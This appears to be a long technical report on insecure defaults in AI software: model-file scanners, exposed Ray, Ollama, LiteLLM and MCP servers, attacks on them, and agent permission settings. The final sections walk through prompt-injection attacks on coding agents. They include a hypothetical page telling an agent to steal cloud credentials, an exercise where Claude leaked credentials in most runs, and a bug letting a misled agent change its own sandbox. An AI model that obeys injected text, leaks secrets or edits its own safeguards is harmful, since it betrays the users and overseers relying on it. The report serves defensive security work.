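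Two of the scanners caught nothing. ClamAV is a general antivirus program and isn't designed for this kind of attack. Picklescan looks for dangerous pickle files, but it identified file types by their extension, so it flagged a malicious pickle file ending in `.pkl` but missed the same file when it ended in `.skops`. The table shows the results from the other two scanners, made by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and the label that users saw.

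| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras file naming an outside function | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras file that turns safe mode off | Suspicious | no verdict | none |
| HDF5 file with a malicious Lambda layer | no result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file with a malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
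| Malicious pickle file ending in `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras models with no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from its scanners, so it can flag a file even when only one scanner detects the problem. Only Protect AI caught the Keras file that named an outside function, and it had added a rule for such files after the flaw became public. But Hugging Face's policy also means that it displays every false alarm. Harmless models with a Lambda layer got the same "Unsafe" label as malicious ones.

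The two Skops files are the most worrying result. Users saw them labelled "Safe", although neither company's scanner supported the format and so neither had really examined them. A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate. The test covered only a handful of files at one point in 2025, which is too few to estimate the scanners' error rate. The companies may have added support for Skops since then.

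### How much do people trust the word?

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 who completed the survey, 53 had loaded or shared models. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each of four short scripts that loaded a shared model, and gave reasons for any discomfort. Two scripts used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, with `weights_only` on or off.

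| Setting | Average comfort | People worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried with safe mode on, as did four of the other 44 participants. The remaining five specialists had stopped worrying or had never worried.

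Only 53 people took part, but the shift for Keras is very unlikely to be luck. If the setting made no difference to people's comfort, a shift this strong would occur about three times in a billion. The PyTorch shift is smaller, and one that strong would occur by chance about five times in a thousand. These figures don't account for how the participants were chosen, and they may not resemble other practitioners. The researchers recruited them through social media and direct contact, and about one in six specialised in security, which is surely more than in the field as a whole. Even if a sample of this size were random, the true share of people who still worry could be anywhere from about 8 to 27 percent.

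Some of the extra comfort was also justified, because safe mode blocks the easiest attack. But the survey suggests that many people believe it provides complete protection, which it has never done.

### Can a flawed protection do more harm than good?

If people believe a setting protects them, they may open files they would otherwise have avoided, or stop using an isolated machine. A setting that blocks only some attacks could then lead to more successful attacks than having no protection. Whether it does depends on what share of attacks it blocks and how much people's behaviour changes.

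Suppose safe mode stops a share *b* of malicious files, and people who trust it open *k* times as many files from strangers. If the proportion of malicious files stays the same, the number of successful attacks is multiplied by *k* × (1 − *b*). If safe mode stops nine attacks in ten, people are worse off only when they open more than ten times as many files. If it stops one in five, opening a quarter more files cancels the benefit.

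The argument is therefore weaker the more real attacks a protection stops. It was strong for `.h5` files in Keras before version 3.11.3, because the setting did nothing for them and any extra confidence it gave users could only do harm. The setting was probably more worthwhile for `.keras` files. The malicious models that Digregorio and colleagues cite from earlier studies of Hugging Face used well-known techniques such as pickle, and the setting would have stopped an attacker who simply put code in a Lambda layer.

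The survey can't be used to estimate *k* because it measures how developers feel, not what they do. A developer with a deadline may open a model despite feeling uneasy, and one who feels comfortable may still download only from well-known companies. The participants also saw `safe_mode=True` on the screen. Someone who relies on the default doesn't type the setting and may not know it exists, so its name can hardly make that person careless. Scanner labels could have a wider effect because they appear next to the file before anyone downloads it. Thirty-nine of the 53 participants said that a site with scanners would make them more comfortable. To find out whether these labels change what developers do, researchers would have to give them a real task and record which files they open and what precautions they take.

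A reassuring name may also discourage overrides. Keras's `safe_mode=False` and PyTorch's `weights_only=False` can both let a file run code, but 44 participants worried about the Keras setting and only 28 about the PyTorch one. They may have known one library better than the other, but the names probably explain part of the gap. A setting named for the danger, like LangChain's `allow_dangerous_deserialization`, would keep this advantage without overstating the protection. When the Skops developers stopped their tool from opening pickle files by default, they called the new setting `allow_pickle`.

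## Why are so many AI servers open to strangers?

Many AI servers accept commands from anyone who can reach them because their developers expected people to run them on a private machine or a closed network and relied on that for protection. When someone moves such a server into a container or onto a cloud machine, it may lose that protection, and the software provides none of its own. The clearest example is Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines. Its developers began turning authentication on by default only in the second half of 2026, more than two years after the security company Oligo reported attacks on it.

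### The address and the credential

A service that listens on localhost (127.0.0.1) receives requests only from programs on the same machine. A computer also has an address on each network it has joined. If the owner sets the service to listen on 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of the computer's addresses, other machines on those networks, such as an office network, can reach it too. If the computer has a public address and no firewall blocks the requests, anyone on the internet can reach it.

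A service can also require a credential, such as a password or a token (a long random string that a program sends with each request). The listening address determines who can reach the service, and only those with the credential can then use it. If an owner uses both protections and misconfigures one, the other still limits access.

| Server | Where it listens by default | What it asks for by default |
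|---|---|---|
| Jupyter | localhost | a random token |
| Ollama | localhost | nothing |
| Ray's dashboard, before version 2.59 | localhost | nothing |
| LiteLLM, before version 1.82.0 | every address | nothing, unless the owner sets a key |

Ollama and Ray's dashboard relied only on the localhost address for protection. That is enough for one person with one laptop, but people often set up a server so that other machines can use it, and then it can no longer listen only on localhost. MongoDB's users had the same problem when their database listened only on localhost and had no password.

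### How containers undo localhost

Many people install AI servers as containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and usually gives it a private network. Inside the container, "localhost" means the container itself, so even the computer running the container can't reach a program that listens only there. People who build container images therefore usually set the program to listen on every address. The official Ollama image does this, although Ollama listens only on localhost by default when installed outside a container.

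This setting exposes nothing by itself, because the container's network is still private. To use the program, the owner has to publish a port, which connects a numbered entrance on the host computer to one in the container. With Docker, the best-known container tool, the short option `-p 11434:11434` publishes Ollama's port on all of the host's addresses, and Ollama's own instructions use this form. To make the port reachable only from the host, the owner has to write `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`. Docker also adds firewall rules for published ports that can bypass rules the owner has set with common Linux firewall tools.

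A home router will usually still block outside connections. On a rented cloud machine with a public address, the only remaining barrier is the provider's firewall, which the owner may have opened to get the service working. A server can end up open to the internet through a series of reasonable steps, without anyone deciding to expose it.

Oligo Security's March 2024 report, *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, describes the same problem with Ray, where ready-made deployment templates on GitHub made the dashboard listen on every address and forwarded its port. Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged users to do the same. More than two years later, Emre Saglam of Anyscale, which develops Ray, still advised users to search their container images and installation recipes for `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0`.

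A platform can supply the protection that the program lacks. Red Hat says that version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its product for running AI workloads, isolates Ray clusters from the rest of the network by default. This helps Red Hat's customers, but someone who copies a template onto a rented machine gets whatever settings the template's author chose.

### Ray's trusted network

Ray is widely used, for example to train models too large for a single computer. The PyTorch Foundation, which took over the project from Anyscale in October 2025, counted more than 237 million downloads.

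A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. The head node runs a dashboard, a web page on port 8265 that also accepts requests from programs. A request can submit a job, which can be any system command, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Until late 2025, Ray had no way to check who had submitted a job.

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale. The company fixed four in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, the missing authorisation check on submitted jobs. It argued that Ray is meant to run code, and that the documentation told users to keep clusters on a strictly controlled network. Anyscale regarded authorisation as something to add later, but said that adding it would be complex and might break existing programs.

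Anyscale was right that this was not a coding mistake, since the job interface worked as its developers intended. But its argument depends on users knowing what the interface does. The industry experts Oligo spoke to did not know that the dashboard accepted jobs and had not heard of the CVE.

The dispute also made the problem harder to detect. The CVE catalogue marked the entry as disputed, and many automatic scanners ignore disputed entries, even one with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list it when Oligo checked. Security teams that did find the entry had no fixed version to install, because Anyscale had not changed the behaviour.

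### Two waves of attacks

By March 2024, Oligo had reported hundreds of compromised Ray clusters and thousands of compromised servers (one cluster can contain many servers). The attackers had mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, but on many machines they could also read the command history. Oligo found database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. An attacker with a Hugging Face token that can change models could replace a company's model with a malicious one.

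Oligo says that the attacks had gone on for seven months, but the evidence for the early part is weak. The first miner it noticed had been running since 21 February 2024. The seven months are counted from 5 September 2023, when a server used by the attackers began accepting connections, but that doesn't show that they had broken into any Ray cluster by then. Oligo also estimates that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. The attackers' profits were surely far smaller.

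In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described the next wave of attacks, in which a different group used the same open interface. The group first sent large numbers of addresses a job containing a command to contact a server that the group monitored. The responses showed which machines were open. The group then used Ray's scheduler to run its program on every machine in the cluster, and set the machines to fetch a new version every 15 minutes.

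The attackers limited their miners to about 60 percent of the processing power, apparently to avoid attention, and hid their GPU use from the dashboard. They also shut down rival groups' miners. GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, but they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub removed the code a week later, they opened a new repository the same day. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign may have begun in September 2024.

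Oligo also reported more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. It had confirmed only that a portion of these were vulnerable or already under an attacker's control, and it said that some were honeypots, although some later accounts describe all of them as compromised. The growth is also uncertain, because a caption in the same article calls it a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier count at around 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

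The attacks are well documented, because Oligo found the attackers' commands in the job histories of compromised clusters. But Oligo sells software that detects such attacks as they happen, so it has a commercial interest in flaws that other scanners miss. It also praised Anyscale's security team for cooperating.

### Tokens that users had to turn on

Three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025) announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray would be able to authenticate requests. All parts of a cluster share one token, which every request must include. Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, was the first with this feature.

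Ray's token authentication was announced as "an opt-out" but shipped as opt-in. Until version 2.59, authentication was off unless the user set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* still describes this as an insecure default, although the CVE catalogue has rejected the entry.

According to *Token Authentication*, a guide for Ray's developers, most of Ray's internal connections check tokens automatically if programmers create them with the standard tools. But programmers have to add the check to each new web service by hand, and if they forget, the service will be open even on a cluster with tokens turned on. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of mistake, which can go unnoticed.

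### Attacks through the browser

Localhost also gave less protection than it appeared to. Versions of Ray before 2.52.0 had a flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a website run commands on a visiting developer's laptop. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how the attack works.

Ray's developers knew that a web page might try to send a job to a copy of Ray on the visitor's own machine. Browsers identify themselves with a line of text called the User-Agent, which normally begins with "Mozilla", so Ray refused job requests whose User-Agent began that way. But web standards let a page's script change this text. Firefox and Safari follow the standards, so a page could get past Ray's check in those browsers, though not in Chrome, which doesn't allow the change.

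Changing the User-Agent got the request past Ray's check, but browsers also restrict what a page can do with other addresses. Attackers get around this restriction with DNS rebinding, which also worked against local MCP servers. It makes the browser treat the copy of Ray on port 8265 as part of the malicious website. The attack required only one visit to a malicious page, or to a harmless page showing a malicious advertisement.

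Version 2.52.0 replaced the User-Agent check with proper controls on requests from browsers. However, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), versions up to 2.53.0 blocked browser requests to submit or change something but not requests to delete something, so a web page could still delete jobs or shut down a model that was serving users. Version 2.54 fixed this.

A token stops this type of attack even if the browser controls fail. The browser stores the token for the dashboard's real address, so it doesn't send the token to the attacker's domain name, and the attacker's script can't guess it. Without a token, each new gap in the browser controls exposes developers again.

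CISA added CVE-2025-62593, a flaw in Ray, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix. US federal agencies had three days to act. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) gives the severity as 9.4. The listing doesn't show how many developers the attackers reached, but the victims must have been running an unpatched version.

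### What version 2.59 leaves open

Two days after the listing, Saglam wrote that tokens were still opt-in and that Anyscale was working to make them the default. The change came in two stages, and only one had reached users by the end of November.

| Version | Released | What happens if the user sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.51 and earlier | before 26 November 2025 | Ray cannot check tokens |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | from 26 November 2025 | tokens are available but off |
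| 2.59 and 2.60 | between late August and late November 2026 | tokens are on for some local clusters |
| 2.61 | not out on 29 November 2026 | tokens are on for every cluster |

On 29 November, Ray's page on PyPI still listed 2.60.1 as the current version.

People start Ray in two main ways, and version 2.59 treats them differently. A script that calls `ray.init()` without an address starts a small cluster on the same machine. Ray now generates a token for this cluster, saves the token in the user's home folder and uses it automatically, so most people who experiment on a laptop will hardly notice.

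People usually begin a larger Ray cluster by running `ray start --head`, which starts a head node that other machines can join. In version 2.59, the command uses a token if it finds one on the machine. Otherwise, according to Ray's documentation, it starts the cluster without authentication and prints a warning.

A developer's laptop, where an earlier script has probably left a token, is now protected either way. A new cloud machine or container has no token unless someone puts one there, so its head node starts open. These machines are also the most likely to have a public address. Version 2.59 therefore gives strong protection against attacks through the browser, which hit local copies of Ray, but much less against the attacks Oligo described in 2024 and 2025.

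Worker nodes don't use the saved token unless the user sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` on them. A worker without this setting can't join a protected head node, even on the same machine. This keeps strangers out, but someone who expands a protected cluster also gets an error, and setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` is one way to clear it. For clusters on remote machines, owners still have to copy the token to every machine or write instructions for Ray's launcher to do it.

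Ray's token never expires, and Ray stores it as plain text. Anyone who can observe traffic on an unencrypted connection can copy the token and use it. Ray's developers tell users not to put a cluster on the internet without encryption, even with tokens turned on.

Ray's documentation for version 2.61 describes a much stricter default. A head node without a token will refuse to start, and the launcher for cloud machines will create a token and copy it to the other machines. Owners can still turn authentication off, but they have to do so on every node and on every machine that sends work to the cluster. If some machines use tokens and others don't, the connection fails, so one forgotten setting can't open the cluster. Turning authentication off by hand will be nearly as much work as distributing the token, which removes one common reason for doing it. However, an owner who builds all machines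 from a single image can turn it off once in that image.

Old versions will remain a problem for years. The Ray 2.61 default does not apply to a template that installs Ray 2.40, and whoever wrote the template may have stopped maintaining it.

### Ollama, reachable despite a safe address

Ollama, which runs language models on people's own computers, has always listened only on localhost by default. But *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 unique, publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Their owners, or the images they installed, had changed the setting that kept the server private.

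An article on longform.social, using data from Censys and its competitor Shodan, gives a much lower figure of about 25,000 to 30,000 hosts on 11 May 2026. The figures differ mainly because SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any time over almost ten months, while the later count covers a single day.

The researchers saw 36 percent of their hosts exactly once. Only about 23,000 appeared regularly, and these accounted for most of the activity. There were 7.23 million sightings, or roughly 24,700 a day, which would match the one-day count if the scanners recorded each available host about once a day. Some hosts were probably the same computer at different times, since more than half were on networks that include home internet providers, which often give a customer a new address. About 25,000 is therefore a better estimate of how many Ollama servers strangers could use on a given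 day, and 175,000 is the number of addresses that had one at some point.

A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can run models on it at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS considers tool calling, in which a model outputs a request to run a program or read a file, the most serious danger. It reports that 48 percent of the hosts supported tool calling. But Ollama only passes on the model's request, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. A stranger who talks directly to Ollama can't use the owner's tools unless such a program is connected and the stranger can reach it. The study doesn't show how often this was the case.

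It also doesn't show why people opened their servers. Some surely wanted to use their home computer from elsewhere and didn't realise that everyone else could use it too. Others may have shared a server on purpose. A safer default address would have made no difference to either group, because Ollama already had one. If Ollama had automatically generated an access token, it would have protected those who opened their servers by accident and let the others choose whom to share with.

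### LiteLLM's sample key

The LiteLLM gateway can store a key for every model provider a company pays, so whoever controls the gateway can spend the company's money on models and read the prompts that pass through. Its master key is the administrator's password, and setting it also turns on authentication.

The security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of them accepted `sk-1234`, the sample key from LiteLLM's setup guide. Of those 294, 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still used the sample key.

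Those 103 owners had kept a password that anyone could look up, despite a warning to change it. The setup guide tells operators to replace the sample key with a long random value, but it still used `sk-1234` in September. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, Wiz says that two common ways of installing LiteLLM still set the sample key as the master key.

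The 191 gateways without a key were open because LiteLLM, before version 1.82.0, gave every caller full administrator rights when it started without a master key. If it had refused to start, the owners would have noticed the missing key within seconds. LiteLLM's developers don't regard such cases as vulnerabilities, and their security policy lists attacks that depend on a missing master key as "explicitly not in scope".

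Wiz also showed that an administrator could make the gateway fetch the login details of the cloud machine it runs on. Nobody has reported an attacker doing this to a real company, but eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz used honeypots to record attacks on LiteLLM and attempts to steal credentials.

A good key doesn't protect against every attack. One flaw in versions before 1.84.0 let callers bypass authentication because the gateway failed to distinguish valid login tokens from invalid ones. Another, which CISA lists as exploited, let attackers reach the database without logging in. Both are ordinary bugs that owners can fix by upgrading, whereas they can change a sample key without an upgrade.

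A company that runs the gateway for its customers can enforce authentication more strictly than LiteLLM's developers can, because users can edit LiteLLM's open-source code on their own machines. *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026) reports that new gateways on Cloudflare's service now require authentication, and that customers can't turn it off through the dashboard or API.

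### Jupyter's token

Jupyter shows that a server can require a credential without much inconvenience to users. Like Ray, it runs whatever code it receives, because its purpose is to let people run code from a browser. Since late 2016 it has required a random token by default. It generates a new token each time the server starts, unless the owner has set a password, and prints a web address that contains the token. On a personal computer it also opens the browser at that address, so the user doesn't have to type or even see the token.

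Jupyter's official container images listen on every network address, as Ollama's does, but they still require a token, which they print as part of a URL. If the owner publishes the port to the whole internet by mistake, a stranger gets a login page.

Wiz found that 9.6 percent of LiteLLM gateways accepted the sample key, almost three times the share of Jupyter Notebook servers that Karl and colleagues found open in 2021. The two scans were five years apart and covered different products, so comparing them can't show how much protection a token provides.

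Ray's developers have now copied the main idea, including the automatic token for local use. Jupyter had an easier problem because usually only one person with one browser needs the token. A Ray cluster may have hundreds of machines that must all receive the same token before they can work together.

### How many AI servers are exposed?

The broadest count comes from Censys. According to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026), the company's annual report counted 164,088 servers with AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63 percent. A preview of the report gave higher figures, about 183,000 and 294,000 addresses, but nearly the same growth (Censys, 2026).

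Anyone can connect to these servers, but many don't let strangers use them. The largest group, 113,926 servers, runs n8n, a program that automates work between other services and normally requires a login. The main worry with n8n is outdated software. Among the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76 percent had at least one critical flaw, although attackers can exploit some of those flaws only on servers with particular settings. Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable or compromised.

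The Censys figures also cast doubt on the count of 230,000 Ray servers from Shodan's data, which is larger than the total Censys found for all AI software a month earlier. Censys may not include Ray among its 43 products. If it does, Ray had at most about 57,000 servers in July, because n8n had more than twice as many as any other product. Honeypots could explain much of the difference. When Wiz searched for LiteLLM again in August, it found more than 85,000 gateways, up from 3,074 in February, and concluded that most were honeypots or test systems.

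The rise of 63 percent does not show that people have become more careless, because far more people were running AI software in July 2026 than nine months before. Exposed servers would have become more common even if the same share of owners had made a mistake. To judge a default, researchers need to measure what share of a product's servers are open, as Karl and colleagues did in 2021 and Wiz did for LiteLLM. No such figure exists for Ray, so it will be hard to tell from scans whether version 2.61 works.

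### An unsafe connection copied between projects

Scans for web pages and well-known ports can easily miss the connections between the parts of an AI server. An inference server for a large model often splits the work between several processes or machines, and many such servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass messages between them. ZeroMQ's Python version has a convenient function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object. Because the function uses pickle, anyone who can send a message to the connection can run commands on the receiving machine.

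In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack exchanged pickle data over a connection that was open to the network and had no authentication. Meta fixed this in October by replacing pickle with plain data. The researchers then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. They called the pattern ShadowMQ and published their findings in November 2025.

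In some cases the copying was easy to trace. SGLang's developers noted in one file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Max Server's developers had taken the same logic from both. Open-source developers often borrow code, which usually saves them from making new mistakes, but here they also copied the assumption that only trusted machines could send messages. The original developers may have had good reason to believe this about their own setup. Someone who copies a single file doesn't see that reason, and the code runs just as well where it doesn't apply.

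Each project then had to be repaired separately. Nvidia made TensorRT-LLM check a cryptographic signature on each message by default, so it rejects messages from senders without the secret key. vLLM's developers left the flaw in their old engine, the part of the program that runs the model, and pointed out that a newer engine without the flaw was already the default. Users who switched back to the old engine for compatibility also restored the unsafe connection. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only a partial fix and Sarathi-Serve had none.

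If `recv_pyobj()` had accepted only plain data unless the programmer asked for more, most of these projects would probably not have had the flaw. A safer default in a library protects the programs built on it, including those whose developers copied the code without thinking about security.

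## What should AI agents be allowed to do by default?

An agent should start with access only to the files, network addresses and credentials that its usual work requires, and software outside the model should enforce those limits. Asking a person to approve each action is less safe than it sounds, because people stop reading the requests. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People also switch off strict limits if the agent can no longer do the job they installed it for.

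### What an agent framework decides

An agent framework gives a language model a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished. The model can act only through the framework, so the framework's defaults limit what the model can do unless someone changes them.

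A framework's developers choose which tools are on after installation, which files and network addresses those tools can reach, and whether a person must approve an action before it happens. Many tools run on separate servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and those servers may or may not require a login.

Telling the model to be careful doesn't set a limit of this kind. Willison (2026) quoted a user who had told the personal assistant OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then had to run to the computer to stop it deleting their emails. The instruction was only text for the model to read, and no software enforced it.

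### One hostile web page under two sets of defaults

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent opens a web page about the error message. An attacker has hidden instructions in the page for agents to find the developer's cloud credentials, send them to a certain address, and add a line to the project that downloads malware. The model treats these instructions as part of its task. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

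| What the model tries | Permissive defaults | Restrictive defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Read the credentials | The agent can open all the developer's files and finds a key that never expires | The agent can see only the project folder and a token that expires within an hour |
| Send them to the attacker | The connection succeeds | The system blocks outgoing connections |
| Add the malicious line | The file changes | The files are read-only, so the change fails |
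| (Later) the attacker tries to get into the cloud account | The key works until someone cancels it | The attacker has no key, and even a leaked token would soon expire |

Restrictive defaults limit the damage from the model's mistake but don't prevent the mistake. The agent might still recommend a malicious line in its answer, and the developer might paste it in by hand.

Each limit covers a gap in the others. Read-only files don't stop an agent from reading a secret and sending it out, and a blocked network doesn't stop it from damaging files. The agent also needs a tool to fetch the web page, and that tool needs an allowlist too, because a model that can choose any address can leak a secret by including it in the address.

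These restrictions also prevent the agent from fixing the bug itself, since it can only propose a change. A more practical default lets it write inside the project folder. The malicious line could then get into the code, and the developer would have to catch it when reviewing the changes.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, checking whether the action matched the user's request would not have caught the problem. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have worked. It doesn't report repeating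 the exercise with those limits on, but blocking the connection to the outside address would prevent Claude from sending the credentials there even if it had read them.

Models have become harder to fool with text from untrusted sources. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents in July 2026, using 72 hostile scenarios run ten times each. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic review of actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to just under 6 percent.

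Real attackers may succeed more often, because they can adapt their attacks to the model they face, while Trajectory Labs used attacks designed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. On a separate benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single try, but 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive tries.

### Was the default or a bug at fault?

LangChain's `allow_dangerous_deserialization` flag already guarded certain pickle files, but a 2025 flaw affected its separate way of saving and loading objects without pickle. LangChain marked its own saved objects with the key `lc`. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions didn't neutralise this key when it appeared in data from a user. An attacker could therefore supply data that LangChain would later load as one of its own objects. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3.

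The missing check was a bug, but a default made it worse. The loader could fill in secrets from the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, points out that this was on by default. Another default limited the damage by allowing LangChain to create objects only from a set of trusted packages.

LangChain's developers fixed the bug and tightened the defaults in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. According to GCVE's *GHSA-c67j-w6g6-q2cm*, the loader now accepts only a short list of core objects, does not load secrets, and blocks templates written in the Jinja2 language. Users can override each of these defaults, but the new options have less alarming names than the old flag. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* shows that `init_validator=None` re-enables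 Jinja2 templates, which can run any Python code. A programmer could easily copy that setting without realising what it allows.

PraisonAI's developers had to correct an insecure default more than once. Version 4.6.34 fixed the old server that shipped without authentication, according to VPNCentral's *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Targeted Within Hours of Public Disclosure*. But PraisonAI's command for generating a new server still left authentication off. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393*, anyone who followed the quickstart guide and its sample settings got a server that listened on every address, required no login and had the owner's model keys in its environment. Until version 4.6.40, owners had to turn authentication on themselves. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) rates the severity of this second problem at 9.8, while OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) rates the first at 7.3.

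Users could also undo PraisonAI's protection with a single setting. GitLab's *GHSA-8ccj-p46r-jwqq* (2026) reports that `PRAISONAI_CALL_AUTH=disabled` removed all authentication from the address used to run agents, and that the program's error messages mentioned this option. As with PyTorch's loading error, users learned how to turn off the protection just when it blocked them.

### Tool servers without a login

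Agents' tool servers can be open to strangers even when the software has no bugs. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, four days after Censys began looking. By 6 May, Censys had found more than 21,000, though part of the increase probably came from scans finding servers that were already there.

Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Censys judged from the tools' names that 1,056 services gave access to databases and 687 offered control of a computer system. About 90 had a tool with a name such as `run_command` or `shell_exec`.

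The MCP specification doesn't require a login, because its designers, like Ray's developers, generally expected servers to run locally or on a trusted network. By the time of the scan, the protocol had added a standard method of authorisation, and 89 percent of the services used a version that supported it. But each operator had to set it up, so servers still didn't require a login by default.

Censys didn't try to use any of the tools, so it counted exposed servers without establishing how many a stranger could have controlled. One server that appeared to hold a company's production keys was probably a honeypot. Others offered news or weather, and their owners may have meant them to be public. But the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) found systematic scanning for MCP servers in 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran none.

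### OpenClaw's changing permissions

OpenClaw lets people send requests to an agent through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that OpenClaw runs a program called the Gateway, which connects those apps to the owner's tools and an outside language model. OpenClaw became popular very quickly in early 2026, when new installations had broad access to the owner's computer by default.

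In early March, OpenClaw (2026) announced that new local installations would start with a `messaging` profile. The agent could send messages, but it couldn't run commands or change files unless the owner allowed it. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on an unofficial site, collected complaints that the agent was now "just chatting". In one GitHub report, a user's agent could no longer read files or run commands, and the suggested remedy was to switch to the `coding` profile. A later code change, OpenClaw's *fix*, made `coding` the default, which restored file and command tools for new installations. Owners who had already chosen a profile kept it.

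Neither change involved a bug. OpenClaw's security guide says that an assistant with one trusted owner can by default run commands on the owner's machine without approval, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The developers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other control. Their reasoning deals with who can give the agent orders, but a trusted owner can still ask it to read a stranger's web page, which could contain a prompt injection. The guide also includes a much stricter configuration that owners can copy, so it is the kind of hardening guide that CISA and its partners criticise.

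OpenClaw's developers have loosened other defaults too. At the end of March, OpenClaw began blocking plugins by default if its scanner found dangerous code in them (OpenClaw, 2026). A later guide, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, says the program has no such built-in blocking, although it warns owners before installing plugins from unfamiliar sources.

OpenClaw's September release notes, *v2026.9.2* (2026), warn that agents on a shared Gateway can now read each other's conversations, including those of other users, unless the owner has restricted access. The change also applies to existing installations where the owner never set the option, so someone who upgrades for security fixes can end up with weaker privacy.

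OpenClaw has also had ordinary bugs. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* describes one, fixed in version 2026.4.20, that let a misled agent change its own sandbox settings.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval for changes, commands and network access. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93 percent of these requests for approval, and it published fuller figures in August 2026.

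| What Claude Code users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started with permission prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had ever turned prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate AI check reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Both the tester and auto mode would have let 110 of the commands through.

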